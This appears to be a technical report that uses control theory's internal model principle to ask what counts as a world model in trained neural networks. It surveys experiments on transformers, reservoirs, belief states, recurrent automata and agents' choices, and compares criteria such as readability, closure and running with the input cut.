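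Their alternative begins with a family of candidate relabelings. For each one, they calculate the matrix P that shows how the relabeling changes the measurements, then find the smallest value of

‖PF − GP‖ / ‖P‖,

where F and G are the matrices fitted to the two systems. This is the commutation error in matrix form. P needn't be square, so the two systems can have different numbers of measurements, whereas the alignment by rotation requires matrices of equal size.

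In one test, Godara and colleagues rewrote a simple system in increasingly distorted coordinates, a change that shouldn't affect the result. The distance computed by their method stayed below about 0.08, while the distance from dynamical similarity analysis rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. But they had given their method a family of relabelings that included the correct one, which an analyst of a trained network usually can't do. Their score also covers only a single step, so the 61-degree network would do well on it.

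In *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) learn a nonlinear change of coordinates that aligns the trajectories of two systems as nearly one to one as possible. With this method, one doesn't have to guess a simple formula for the relabeling, but the checks on new runs and untrained networks matter more.

### Matching events instead of trajectories

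Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, argue that demanding an exact match is unrealistic even for controllers that engineers design. Exact regulation requires every parameter of the internal model to equal the corresponding parameter of the outside process. An integrator avoids this problem because the rule "stay constant" has no parameters. But a pendulum or a synapse has several, and in a variable environment they may have no true values. A controller can estimate parameters as it runs, but according to the paper, control engineers have found that this makes it less robust.

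Stronger error feedback reduces the mismatch without removing it. Suppose the 61-degree network corrects a tenth of its phase error at each step. Its lead then settles at 10 degrees, where each correction cancels the one degree the network gains per step. Correcting a fifth reduces the lead to 5 degrees.

Sepulchre and colleagues propose regulating events instead of whole trajectories. An event is a discrete occurrence in a continuous motion, such as a pendulum crossing a given angle or a neuron firing a spike. Many different trajectories produce the same events, so matching events is a weaker requirement. They illustrate this with a 1995 experiment by Mainen and Sejnowski, who stimulated the same neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, the spike times drifted apart between trials after the first few spikes. When every trial used the same fluctuating current, the neuron fired at nearly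 the same times in each.

In *Event Disturbance Rejection*, Cecconi, Bin and colleagues (2025) simulate a controller that must prevent a neuron from firing in response to a disturbance. Two model neurons that inhibit each other produce the disturbance, and the controller contains a copy of the pair. If the copy is exact, the controlled neuron's output goes to zero. If the copy's parameters differ from the pair's, some output remains, but the neuron still doesn't spike, because the controller only has to keep the uncancelled disturbance below the firing threshold. The controller still needs an internal model. Cecconi and colleagues show that if it contained a single neuron instead of the pair, that neuron would stop firing as soon as regulation succeeded and could no longer cancel the disturbance.

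The analyst would list the events in the outside system and in the trained network, then test whether each network event leads to the next as it should. Wonham's version of the condition for plain sets then applies again. *Discrete Event System Modeling of Neuromorphic Circuits* (2025) explores how to extract such a list from a continuous circuit. The analyst has to choose the events before running the test, because almost any two systems match if the list is coarse enough.

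A network that drifts will eventually fail the test, even if the test compares only events. Without correction, the 61-degree network produces one cycle too many in every 360 steps. If correction holds its lead at a steady 10 degrees, it produces the right number indefinitely. Rounding to the nearest of the six phases after every update would work even better, because 61 degrees would become 60 each time and no error would accumulate. A language model may have similar protection when it writes text, because it feeds back a discrete token instead of the probabilities behind it.

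Events also complicate the input-cut test. Sepulchre and colleagues recommend "excitable" generators, which rest until a small trigger sets off a large, brief response. The generators' timing is reliable because the triggers keep correcting it, but without triggers the generators produce nothing, so they fail the input-cut test however well they follow events. The group's pendulum controller, by contrast, uses four model neurons that keep a rhythm by themselves, and the pendulum's events only advance or delay that rhythm.

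Sepulchre and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that no theory of event regulation existed. Cecconi, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-based analysis of neuromorphic feedback systems*, have since analyzed a simple case, in which a neuron and a pendulum take turns triggering each other. They describe each system only by its response delay as a function of the intervals between earlier triggers. A system's gain is the largest possible ratio of a change in its delay to a change in those intervals. If the two gains add up to less than 1, there is exactly one steady rhythm, and bounded timing disturbances cause only bounded errors. In their simulation, the neuron's delay of 0.945 and the pendulum's of 5.094 add up to a predicted period of 6.039, which matched the period of the full system. Neither the neuron nor the pendulum oscillates alone, so cutting the input to either one would end the rhythm.

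## What have tests of this kind found in trained networks?

Researchers have carried out most steps of this procedure on trained networks, but rarely several steps on the same network. The clearest results come from small networks that learned to predict a process whose rule the experimenters wrote.

### Transformers that predict an oscillator

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) studied a weight bobbing on a spring without friction, which control theorists would treat as an exosystem. The weight's state is its position and velocity, and each time step multiplies this state by a matrix. If the time step is a sixth of the period, the matrix's characteristic polynomial is z² − z + 1, so the six-step signal is the same motion in different coordinates.

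They generated 5,000 series of 65 steps, each with its own frequency, time step and starting state. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, to predict the next position and velocity from all the earlier ones. The matrix differs from one series to the next, so the weights can't contain it. A transformer that uses the matrix has to compute it from the series so far, and an analyst may then be able to read it from the activations.

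Kantamneni and colleagues considered three numerical methods a transformer might use. The matrix exponential multiplies the latest state by the exact update matrix. A Taylor expansion approximates that matrix by a sum of powers, and a linear multistep method combines several past states with their rates of change. Each method needs its own coefficients, and the researchers looked for all of them in the activations.

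| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of a linear probe for the coefficients | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation, across models, between probe quality and prediction accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of the activations' variance that the coefficients explain | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing with activations rebuilt from the coefficients | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

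The last row reports an intervention in which the researchers replaced a layer's activations with ones computed from the coefficients alone. When they used the matrix exponential to compute the replacements, 18 of the 25 transformers still predicted better than a constant guess. They also computed replacements for a different time step or frequency, and the matrix exponential again gave the best predictions for the altered series. They suspect that the other two methods' scores are by-products of the matrix exponential, because artificial activations built only from it gave those methods similar scores on the probe and variance measures.

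These experiments look for the exosystem's rule rather than its state, because the transformers receive the position and velocity at every step, and finding those in the activations would mean little. The result still fits the framework if one treats the matrix as a constant part of a larger exosystem's state, alongside the changing position and velocity. The study then shows that this constant part is readable and that most of the transformers use it. It doesn't show that a transformer would continue the motion by itself, because Kantamneni and colleagues report no input-cut test. Such a test would need some adaptation, since a transformer takes a step only when it receives an input. An analyst could replace the observations with blank entries, but only if the network's training had included blanks.

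The evidence was much weaker for a spring with friction. The matrix exponential's probe score fell to 0.54, and its share of the variance fell to 0.16. The three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variance. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the transformer may have used a method that wasn't on their list, or that decaying motion needs less precise prediction. They therefore caution against generalizing from the frictionless case.

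### A reservoir that becomes a generator

Work from October 2026 comes closer to the full control-theoretic condition, though for a network in which training changes only the readout. Saqib and Padoan (2026), in *The internal model principle in reservoir computing*, start from the driven equation, T S = G T + B U, where G is the network's own update and B U brings in the signal. Suppose training finds a readout R that recovers the signal exactly from the settled network, so that R T = U. Substituting R T for U gives

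T S = (G + B R) T.

G + B R is the network's update when its readout supplies its input, so the homomorphism condition here involves no outside input. Saqib and Padoan prove that T is injective if the exosystem's state can be worked out from its signal over time. When T is injective, the network with its loop closed contains a complete copy of the exosystem, whatever weights it had before training, although with the loop open it is an ordinary driven filter.

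Accurate prediction during training doesn't guarantee that the closed loop will behave well. To see why, suppose a copying network stores the last three values of the six-step signal, a, b and d, with a the newest. While the network receives the signal, a − b + d is always zero, so the readout

a − b + k(a − b + d)

predicts the next value perfectly for any number k. When the readout feeds the input, the network has the signal's two eigenvalues and a third one equal to k. If k is 2, any departure of a − b + d from zero doubles at every step, although the training error was zero.

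In Saqib and Padoan's simulation, three units that fade at different rates receive a sine wave. The third eigenvalue depends on the network's starting state, because only the first moments of a run, before the network settles, contain information about it. Readouts trained on finite runs also missed the exact eigenvalues of the sine wave. When the units started at zero, the closed loop's output grew without limit for every training length shown. From another starting state, with enough training, the output faded away, like that of the network that loses 1% per step.

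Even with an exact readout, a small disturbance at the sine wave's own frequency produces an error in the closed loop that keeps growing, just as the six-step controller's output would grow if its error input were the six-step signal. A linear network with a linear readout can exactly continue only signals that some finite linear system can generate. The theorems establish what training must achieve for a copy to exist, but the demonstrations use small, hand-picked systems with untrained recurrent weights.

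### Beliefs about a hidden process

Much recent work on language models uses random processes, in which no network can predict every symbol. A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and these probabilities together are called the observer's belief.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who has seen no digits gives each position in the pattern a probability of 1/3. After a 1, the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. If another 0 follows, the observer knows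 that the fixed 1 comes next.

In general, let η be the present belief, written as a row of probabilities. For each symbol x, let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. Then

new belief = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)).

The belief is therefore closed, with the symbols as input, but the next-symbol probabilities alone are not, as with the six-step signal. In the example, an observer who has seen 1, 0 and one who has seen 0, 1 both consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. If a 0 arrives, the first should then expect a 1 and the second a 0.

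Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers calculated the correct belief for every possible input sequence and fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations at each position to the belief. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, including on the 80% of cases left out of the fit. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

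Mess3 can't show whether a transformer represents more than its next-symbol prediction, because each belief about its hidden state gives a different prediction. This can be tested with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ, because many of the 36 possible beliefs about its state predict the same next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the transformer matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol probabilities. The full set of beliefs appeared only in the activations of all the layers together, not in any single layer.

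Shai and colleagues say they tested only the geometry of the beliefs, not whether the transformer updates them by Bayes's rule. Correct readings must follow Bayes's rule on ordinary data, so their result shows that the belief is readable and closed on recorded runs, but it does not show how the transformer arrives at each new belief.

Board games are the special case without uncertainty. Shai and colleagues point out that the position on an Othello board determines which continuations are possible, so the belief is the board. Other researchers had already found the board in the activations of a transformer trained on Othello moves. The board is closed with moves as input, but the transformer also keeps the list of moves, so it could recompute the board from that list each time.

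### How a small transformer arrives at a belief

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 compute beliefs. They found that attention starts from the belief of an observer who has seen no symbols and adds a separate correction for each symbol so far, rather than updating one belief into the next. The corrections shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past, and the rest of the layer then bends the sum into the correct shape.

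The factor comes from the hidden process. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, its transition matrix has the eigenvalue 1 − 3x, and the attention weights shrink by that factor with each step back. With x at 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a symbol three steps back has about a sixth of the weight of the newest one. The theory also correctly predicted that transformers with one attention head would do worse when x is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign, which a single head can't do because attention weights are never negative. Transformers with two heads learned the predicted alternation.

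A recurrent network could compute the same sum by keeping 55% of its old state at each step and adding the newest correction, and 0.55 would then be an eigenvalue of its update. In the transformer, this factor appears in the attention weights on old symbols. A one-layer transformer computes its keys and values before attention combines any symbols, so a finished belief at one position can't affect any later position. The outside process has clearly shaped the network's weights, but the network doesn't compute each belief from the previous one.

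Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found a network even more like the copying network. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on another three-state process, and its attention settled on a few recent symbols. They then calculated the best linear predictor from the last eight symbols, which was almost identical to the transformer's output weights. This is stronger evidence than matching behavior because it identifies both parts of the mechanism, the stored window and the readout.

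These results may not carry over to deeper transformers, in which later layers can use the beliefs that earlier layers computed at previous positions.

### Language models given an unfamiliar process

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the search to six off-the-shelf language models with roughly two to nine billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. A model has to infer both the process and its current state from the letters.

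For each sequence, the researchers fitted a linear probe on 1,000 positions near the end and tested it on 4,000 others. In the best layer, its R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the process and model. The probe failed when they shuffled the beliefs. But for most kinds of process, sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before also gave surprisingly high scores, so the score alone exaggerates how much of the belief the activations contain. Consistent with this, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last four letters or so, although its activations seemed to hold enough information for better predictions.

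Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten positions, replacing the part that encodes the belief with the encoding of a different belief. The model's next prediction moved toward the probabilities that the new belief implies. The effect was strongest in the final third of the layers, and inserting random beliefs didn't produce it. The model therefore uses the belief, or something closely tied to it, to make its predictions.

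When researchers changed the belief in early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction. This would be expected if the model works out the belief again from the letters, which the intervention left in place. It isn't proof, because a model that carried its belief forward could also restore the prediction from a backup.

The evidence from Balcells and colleagues supports the claim that the network has a readable belief that affects its present output. Their intervention doesn't test whether one belief produces the next, because they measured its effect at a position they had edited. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the part of the belief that goes beyond the next prediction influences later positions.

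Dai and colleagues also tested 12 off-the-shelf language models on 75 hidden Markov processes and found that no single prediction method consistently matched the models. They found that the early layers contained information needed for particular methods, but later computation did not use it.

### Recurrent networks that become finite automata

A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol, so looking for one in a network is a direct test of closure. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), a paper on building such machines from networks, traces the idea to Giles and colleagues, who in the early 1990s grouped a recurrent network's states into clusters and treated each cluster as a state of an automaton. The paper also cites a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language (one that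 a finite automaton can recognize) must organize its states to match the automaton. Casey's theorem resembles the internal model principle, which also relies heavily on robustness.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed the process during training. Their network of 100 units received a string of zeros and ones and had to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. The correct automaton has two states. A 1 switches between them and a 0 leaves the state alone. The researchers trained the network on every string of up to ten digits, and it went on to give correct answers for strings of up to 10,000.

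To extract an automaton, they recorded the network's state after each string and followed where each new digit took it. Two strings that led to the same activations counted as one state, since the network must treat them alike from then on. Early in training, the network had a separate state for almost every string, like a lookup table. Once it fitted the training data, states began to merge, until finitely many remained. At that point, the network's outputs became correct for strings of all lengths. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on all future outputs.

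A copying network can't do this task, however many inputs it stores, because changing a single digit from before its window changes the correct answer. The parity network therefore has to carry the answer in its state. If every digit is a 1, the input doesn't show whether the count is odd, yet the extracted automaton alternates between its two answers forever, which makes it a generator for a two-step signal under this constant input.

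Merging also protects the network from slow drift, as rounding to the nearest phase would protect the 61-degree network.

The result is strong evidence of closure and of a state that the network carries and uses. It is less impressive as the discovery of a hidden variable, because the network's task was to report that variable. The network also kept separate states for some short strings, which the task doesn't require, so the map from the network to the two-state automaton is surjective but not injective. Parity also has only two values. For networks whose inputs are numbers, *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes a method for extracting automata with very large or even infinite input alphabets.

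### Integrators and oscillators in learned controllers

Trained controllers are a natural place to look for an integrator or an oscillator that matches a disturbance, because the internal model principle began with controllers. Engineers, however, have mostly supplied the integrator themselves. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds an integrator to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper describes recurrent networks as the obvious alternative but says they were hardly compatible with the leading training algorithms of the time.

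*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) describes the standard industrial controller as a recurrent network. Its memory holds the last error and the running total of the error, and its readout has three weights. Training finds the best weights for a given cost function, but the integrator is built into the design, so it doesn't have to be learned. The paper also proves that an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, can't reproduce an integrator at all times, because its output is bounded and a running total isn't. It can learn to do so for sequences of the lengths it was trained on. In a working control loop, that may be enough if the total settles, as the cruise controller's does.

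In Ger and Barak (2025), *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, a recurrent network of 100 units learns to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. The network receives the mass's position but not its velocity, and its output accelerates the mass. It first learns to push against the mass's current position. If the push is k times the position, the loop's eigenvalues have magnitude √(1 + k), so the mass swings ever more widely. The loss then stays nearly flat until the network learns to account for velocity, which brings the loop's largest eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude.

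Ger and Barak call this stage "building a world model". In this report's terms, velocity belongs to the plant, and no exosystem disturbs the mass. The network can also find the velocity without a model that runs by itself, since the present velocity equals the latest change in position plus the last push. The experiment does show that velocity matters to the network's control. It also shows why the network and mass need to be analyzed together, since their combined eigenvalues revealed the stages of learning and the network's own eigenvalues were not enough.

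Oscillations are easier to find. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained several kinds of recurrent network to navigate mazes and play simple video games. Each network attempted the same task repeatedly, keeping its state each time the task restarted. After a few attempts, the state settled into a closed loop, and it returned to that loop after the researchers disturbed either the network or its environment. In untrained networks, small disturbances grew instead.

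Li, Wu and colleagues explain this apparent internal oscillator as a response to a rhythm in the environment. The driven pair of units gets its rhythm from outside in the same way. In their explanation, each restart gives the network nearly the same observations in the same order, and the network's activity comes to repeat with them because disturbances in it fade. If the observations stopped changing, the loop would probably shrink to a single state.

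None of these studies reports a learned controller whose state matches the disturbance it cancels. One may well exist, especially where an integrator would be enough. A search for a complete copy could also miss what such a controller contains. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a recurrent policy doesn't need a full belief about the outside world, only the quantity its best action depends on, which is how the value of a situation would change if the situation changed slightly. An immersion, unlike a complete copy, can leave out what the policy doesn't need.

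### The step most often missing

The table grades the main experiments. "Without news" means that the network receives no input that would reveal the variable's present value.

| Experiment | Variable sought | Readable | Closed on recorded runs | Continues without news | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Update matrix of an oscillator | yes | not tested | not tested | yes, in most models |
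| Saqib and Padoan | State of a linear exosystem | yes | yes | only with the readout fed back | yes |
| Shai and colleagues | Belief | yes | yes, since it is readable | not tested | not tested |
| Piotrowski and colleagues | Belief, in one layer | yes | yes, since it is readable | no | not tested separately |
| Balcells and colleagues | Belief, in language models | yes | approximately, since it is readable | not tested | yes, for the next letter |
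| van Rossem and Saxe | Parity | yes | yes | yes, according to the automaton | yes |

No experiment in the table applies the full control-theoretic condition to a network with trained recurrent weights. The experiment on the parity network comes closest, but the system that network models changes only in response to inputs, whereas an exosystem changes without any input. The step most often missing is to withhold the informative input, shift the network's state once, and follow the effect over many steps.

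Part of the reason is practical, since a transformer can't take a step without a new token. But the belief experiments could test the update without cutting the input. In the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit, the beliefs after 1, 0 and after 0, 1 give the same next prediction. An analyst could give a transformer 1, 0, replace its belief at the last position with the belief for 0, 1, and then supply another 0. The transformer should then predict 0 if it carries its belief forward, or 1 if it recomputes the belief from the digits. Because the swap doesn't alter the correct prediction at its own position, any change in the later prediction would have to come from the substituted belief. In a one-layer transformer, swapping the finished belief could have no such effect.

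## What would these criteria count as a world model, and what would they leave out?

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of "world model", so there is no standard to check the structural criteria against. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Applying all the criteria to the same systems at least shows which systems meet each one.

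The table does this for seven systems. The copying network and an untrained recurrent network both receive the six-step signal 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1. The reactive policy is a feedforward network that responds to the signal's latest value, which counts here as its state. The Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity from inexact readings, and its estimate is used to control something. The simulator computes an environment's next state from a given state and a proposed action.

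| System | Readable | Closed on recorded runs | Closed with the input cut | Used by the system | Predicts the effects of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator in a cruise controller | yes, once settled | yes, once settled | yes | yes | no |
| Copying network | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rock on the beach | yes, with the right grouping | yes | yes | no | no |
| Recurrent network with random weights | yes, almost surely | yes, once settled | no | no | no |
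| Reactive policy | latest value only | no | no | yes | no |
| Kalman filter | approximately | no | yes, if its corrections are zero | yes | only if its update includes them |
| Simulator | yes, if kept in step | yes, given the actions | yes, given the actions | only if the system consults it | yes |

### Why an integrator passes and a Kalman filter doesn't

Anything that stays constant follows the same rule as a constant slope, so following that rule alone seems too little to count as having a model. An integrator also has a total that is set by the error. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) states the requirement in general terms. To adapt to every signal in some class, a system needs a part that is driven by the error and that can produce exactly the signals in that class when the error is zero. At zero error, an integrator can hold any constant value and do nothing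 else, so it contains a complete model of constants.

A Kalman filter can be almost the same device as the cruise controller. Suppose a quantity changes at each step by a random amount with variance 1, and a sensor measures it with an error of variance 2. Once the filter has settled, it moves its estimate halfway to each new reading. The estimate is then a running total of half of each prediction error, much as the controller keeps a running total of the speed error. The estimate's error has a variance of 1, half that of a single reading. But by the classical condition the filter contains no model, because the present estimate doesn't determine the next one. If the estimate is 8, a reading of 10 moves it to 9 and a reading of 6 moves it to 7.

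Whether the filter satisfies the condition depends partly on its surroundings. If the quantity stopped changing and the sensor became exact, the prediction error would shrink to zero and the same filter would satisfy the condition. Baltieri and colleagues point out that the classical definition also requires a model's beliefs to be disjoint, meaning that no outside state is compatible with two different states of the model. A Kalman filter's beliefs overlap, since estimates of 7 and 8 are both compatible with a true value of 7.5.

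The filter is also an example of a system that fails on recorded runs but passes when its input is cut. In normal use, new readings keep correcting the estimate. If an analyst holds the correction at zero, the estimate stays at 8, which is the best prediction for a quantity that is equally likely to rise or fall. The variance of its error grows by 1 at each step. The analyst has to set the correction to zero rather than the reading, because readings of zero would pull the estimate down from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1.

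The outside system can be read from the random network's state because the effect of the network's starting state fades. The same property makes the network fail when the input is cut. If the effect also fades with the input off, the network cannot continue the six-step cycle, because two copies started at different points would have to converge, but on the cycle they would stay apart forever. Sepulchre and colleagues give the general result that a system of this kind, running by itself, can only settle at a single resting state.

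### Three limits of the control-theoretic notion

In control theory, the exosystem is unaffected by the controller. This assumption fits a hill, but not a chess opponent or a person talking to a chatbot, who respond to what the controller does. If we count the responsive part of the environment as part of the plant, the theorem by Baltieri and colleagues about the full system still applies. But the resulting model predicts only what happens when the controller behaves as it always does, not what would happen if it did something else.

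The theorem also applies only where regulation already succeeds. Baltieri and colleagues assume that the system eventually reaches the target set from any starting state and then stays there. With the same parameters, the car in the cruise-control example would need about 107% of full throttle to hold 20 meters per second in fourth gear on a 7-degree slope. It can't return to its set speed, so the error never reaches zero and the integrator's total keeps growing. The integrator is the same one that passed on the 4-degree hill, but the theorem no longer applies because the engine is too weak. A trained network could likewise contain an excellent model of a process that it lacks the means to control.

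The third limit is that the updates must be deterministic. A deterministic system that runs by itself can't stay in step with a random process. It would match ten fair coin tosses only about once in a thousand attempts. To keep up, it has to take in observations, which violates error feedback. This matters for language models because text is partly unpredictable. The beliefs that researchers have found in transformers fail the classical condition for the same reason as the Kalman filter, although they are some of the best evidence that these networks track an outside process.

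### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent's behavior can also reveal a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies environments with finitely many states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other and an action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals. Richens and colleagues count a close approximation of the transition probabilities as a world model, and they prove that one can calculate such an approximation from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent.

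The method makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose an analyst wants to know how often action a in state s leads to state s′. Both goals require the agent to try the action ten times, but one requires it to reach s′ at most k times and the other requires more than k. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. If the true probability is 0.3, the agent has a 38% chance of reaching s′ at most twice and a 65% chance of reaching it at most three times. A capable agent therefore chooses "more than" when k is 2 and "at most" when k is 3. Because the choice switches at three out of ten, the analyst estimates the probability as 0.3.

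A goal's depth is the number of subgoals it contains. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true transition probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P at 0.3 and n at 101, the bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. Skill at long tasks therefore implies fairly accurate knowledge even when the agent often fails. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.0045, more than four times P, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

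Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n. They also prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must achieve on the next step, no procedure can use its choices to narrow down the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. This supports the conclusion that a purely reactive policy need not have a model.

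The extracted model need not correspond to anything in the agent's state. To pursue the goals in this method, an agent only has to remember whether it has made its first move. After that, it can always head for s and take action a, and the outcome then depends on chance. Two memory states would be enough in an environment with 20 states, because the knowledge lies in the rule that links each goal to a first move. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* describes a more extreme case where all the environment's states look alike to the agent. The optimal agent can then move at random after its first choice, and may achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

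For agents that choose partly at random, the same paper requires δ to be below one half. An agent that always tossed a coin to choose between the two goals would reveal nothing, yet its chance of success would always be at least half the best possible.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires good performance only on average and draws conclusions about the agent's memory. Suppose an agent sees only part of its environment, and two histories imply clearly different things about what it will observe next. If the agent does well on tests that depend on the difference, its memory must distinguish the two histories. This resembles Wonham's requirement that the map from exosystem to controller be injective, but the memory can still rely on new observations at every step.

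Nayebi also proves that recovering the effects of actions isn't generally enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, if each of two drugs cures half of all patients, those probabilities don't determine whether the second drug would have cured a patient whom the first cured. A "yes" in the table's last column therefore covers only the general effects of an action.

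Real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others, so a guarantee that assumes uniform competence may never apply to them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore proposes examining one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition.

Because the procedure works from an agent's choices, it applies to any architecture and needs no access to the weights. Richens and colleagues also point out that when a probe succeeds, the model might be in the network, in the probe or partly in each. Their procedure avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't fit a map to activations. But it can underestimate what an agent knows. An agent that understands its environment but plans badly will make poor choices, and a probe might find knowledge that those choices don't reflect.

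### Recovering the variables behind the data

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) defines learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that produced the network's data. It assumes that these variables, z, produce the observed data x through an invertible function. A representation Φ then learns the world model if Φ(x) = T(z) for some simple transformation T, such as reordering the variables. But the data alone don't identify the right variables, because other sets of variables would fit the data equally well.

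Zhang and colleagues argue that neural networks' frequent preference for simple solutions can settle which variables a network represents. They treat each variable as either 1 or −1, since computers store everything as bits. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of variables in any one product. Suppose the true variables are z₁ and z₂. A network could represent these or the pair z₁ and z₁z₂, which contains the same information. With the second pair, the network has to multiply its two variables to get z₂, but it gets z₁z₂ without any multiplication.

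If all tasks are equally likely, these advantages and disadvantages cancel out, so neither representation gives simpler solutions on average. If tasks that are simple in the true variables are even slightly more common, the true variables give simpler solutions overall. Zhang and colleagues prove that as the number of tasks grows, the representation with the lowest total degree recovers the true variables, apart from their order and signs. On a single task, a bias toward simple solutions does not favor recovering the true variables.

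The strongest argument for this notion is that recovering the hidden variables can help a network generalize beyond its training data. Zhang and colleagues study certain tasks whose answer is always 1 or −1, with a network trained on only some combinations of those variables. They prove that, across all combinations, the simplest direct solution has a larger mean squared error than a network that always answers zero. A solution that uses the recovered variables makes no errors.

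The theorem assumes that training finds the simplest solution exactly, and that some tasks require the network to output individual hidden variables almost directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the second assumption is often unnecessary. They also prove that an unsuitable architecture can lead to the wrong variables. In a small experiment on thrown and colliding objects, they replaced half of the activation functions in a transformer's feedforward layers with linear or quadratic ones. Both versions had almost no training error, but the modified one was more accurate when the objects had new speeds and sizes.

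These hidden variables have no update rule, so the definition has no equivalent of closure. If the hidden variables are the signal's last two values, the copying network recovers them perfectly because it stores its input. The definition by Zhang and colleagues allows this case, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that a model must not be equally readable from the input would exclude it.

### Must a model run offline?

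Many researchers value internal models because they let an agent consider an action without taking it. Thobani cites a 2019 paper by McNamee and Wolpert on biological control that gives this reason. This ability is also the best argument for requiring that a model can run offline and that its variables represent something the agent can use. A driver deciding whether to overtake can't observe the outcome before making the maneuver. The copying network and the reactive policy can't help with such a decision, because their contents depend on what is happening now.

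Enactivists reject the requirement because they locate the model in an organism's whole pattern of activity. Discussing a 2020 enactivist paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, Thobani objects that this notion of a model may be too weak to exclude trivial cases. This notion also fits poorly with the goal of considering actions without taking them, since the actions are part of the model.

The enactivists' best evidence comes from systems that succeed without any obvious model, and Virgo and colleagues note that artificial life research has produced many of them. Anyone who insists on an offline representation may search such a system for a component that doesn't exist, and overlook how its body and surroundings help it succeed. Virgo and colleagues prefer to ask how closely a system is intertwined with its environment. Systems range from the doorstop, which has a single unchanging belief,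 to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue and determine where to look next. They also suggest that one could score competing interpretations of a system numerically, though they don't propose a score.

Whether a model has to run offline seems to depend on the task. Holding a car at a set speed doesn't require comparing possible futures, but choosing between two routes usually does. Running offline also isn't enough for planning. An integrator keeps its total indefinitely when the error is held at zero, but it can't be used to compare two actions.

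### Which notion suits which question?

How well a system will predict under new conditions depends on what is new. If the same process starts from a different state and observations continue, even the copying network predicts correctly, because its readout contains the rule. If the observations stop, a system can predict correctly only if it is closed with the input cut. If the agent takes actions it has never tried, it needs a "yes" in the last column, which the method by Richens and colleagues tests for most directly.

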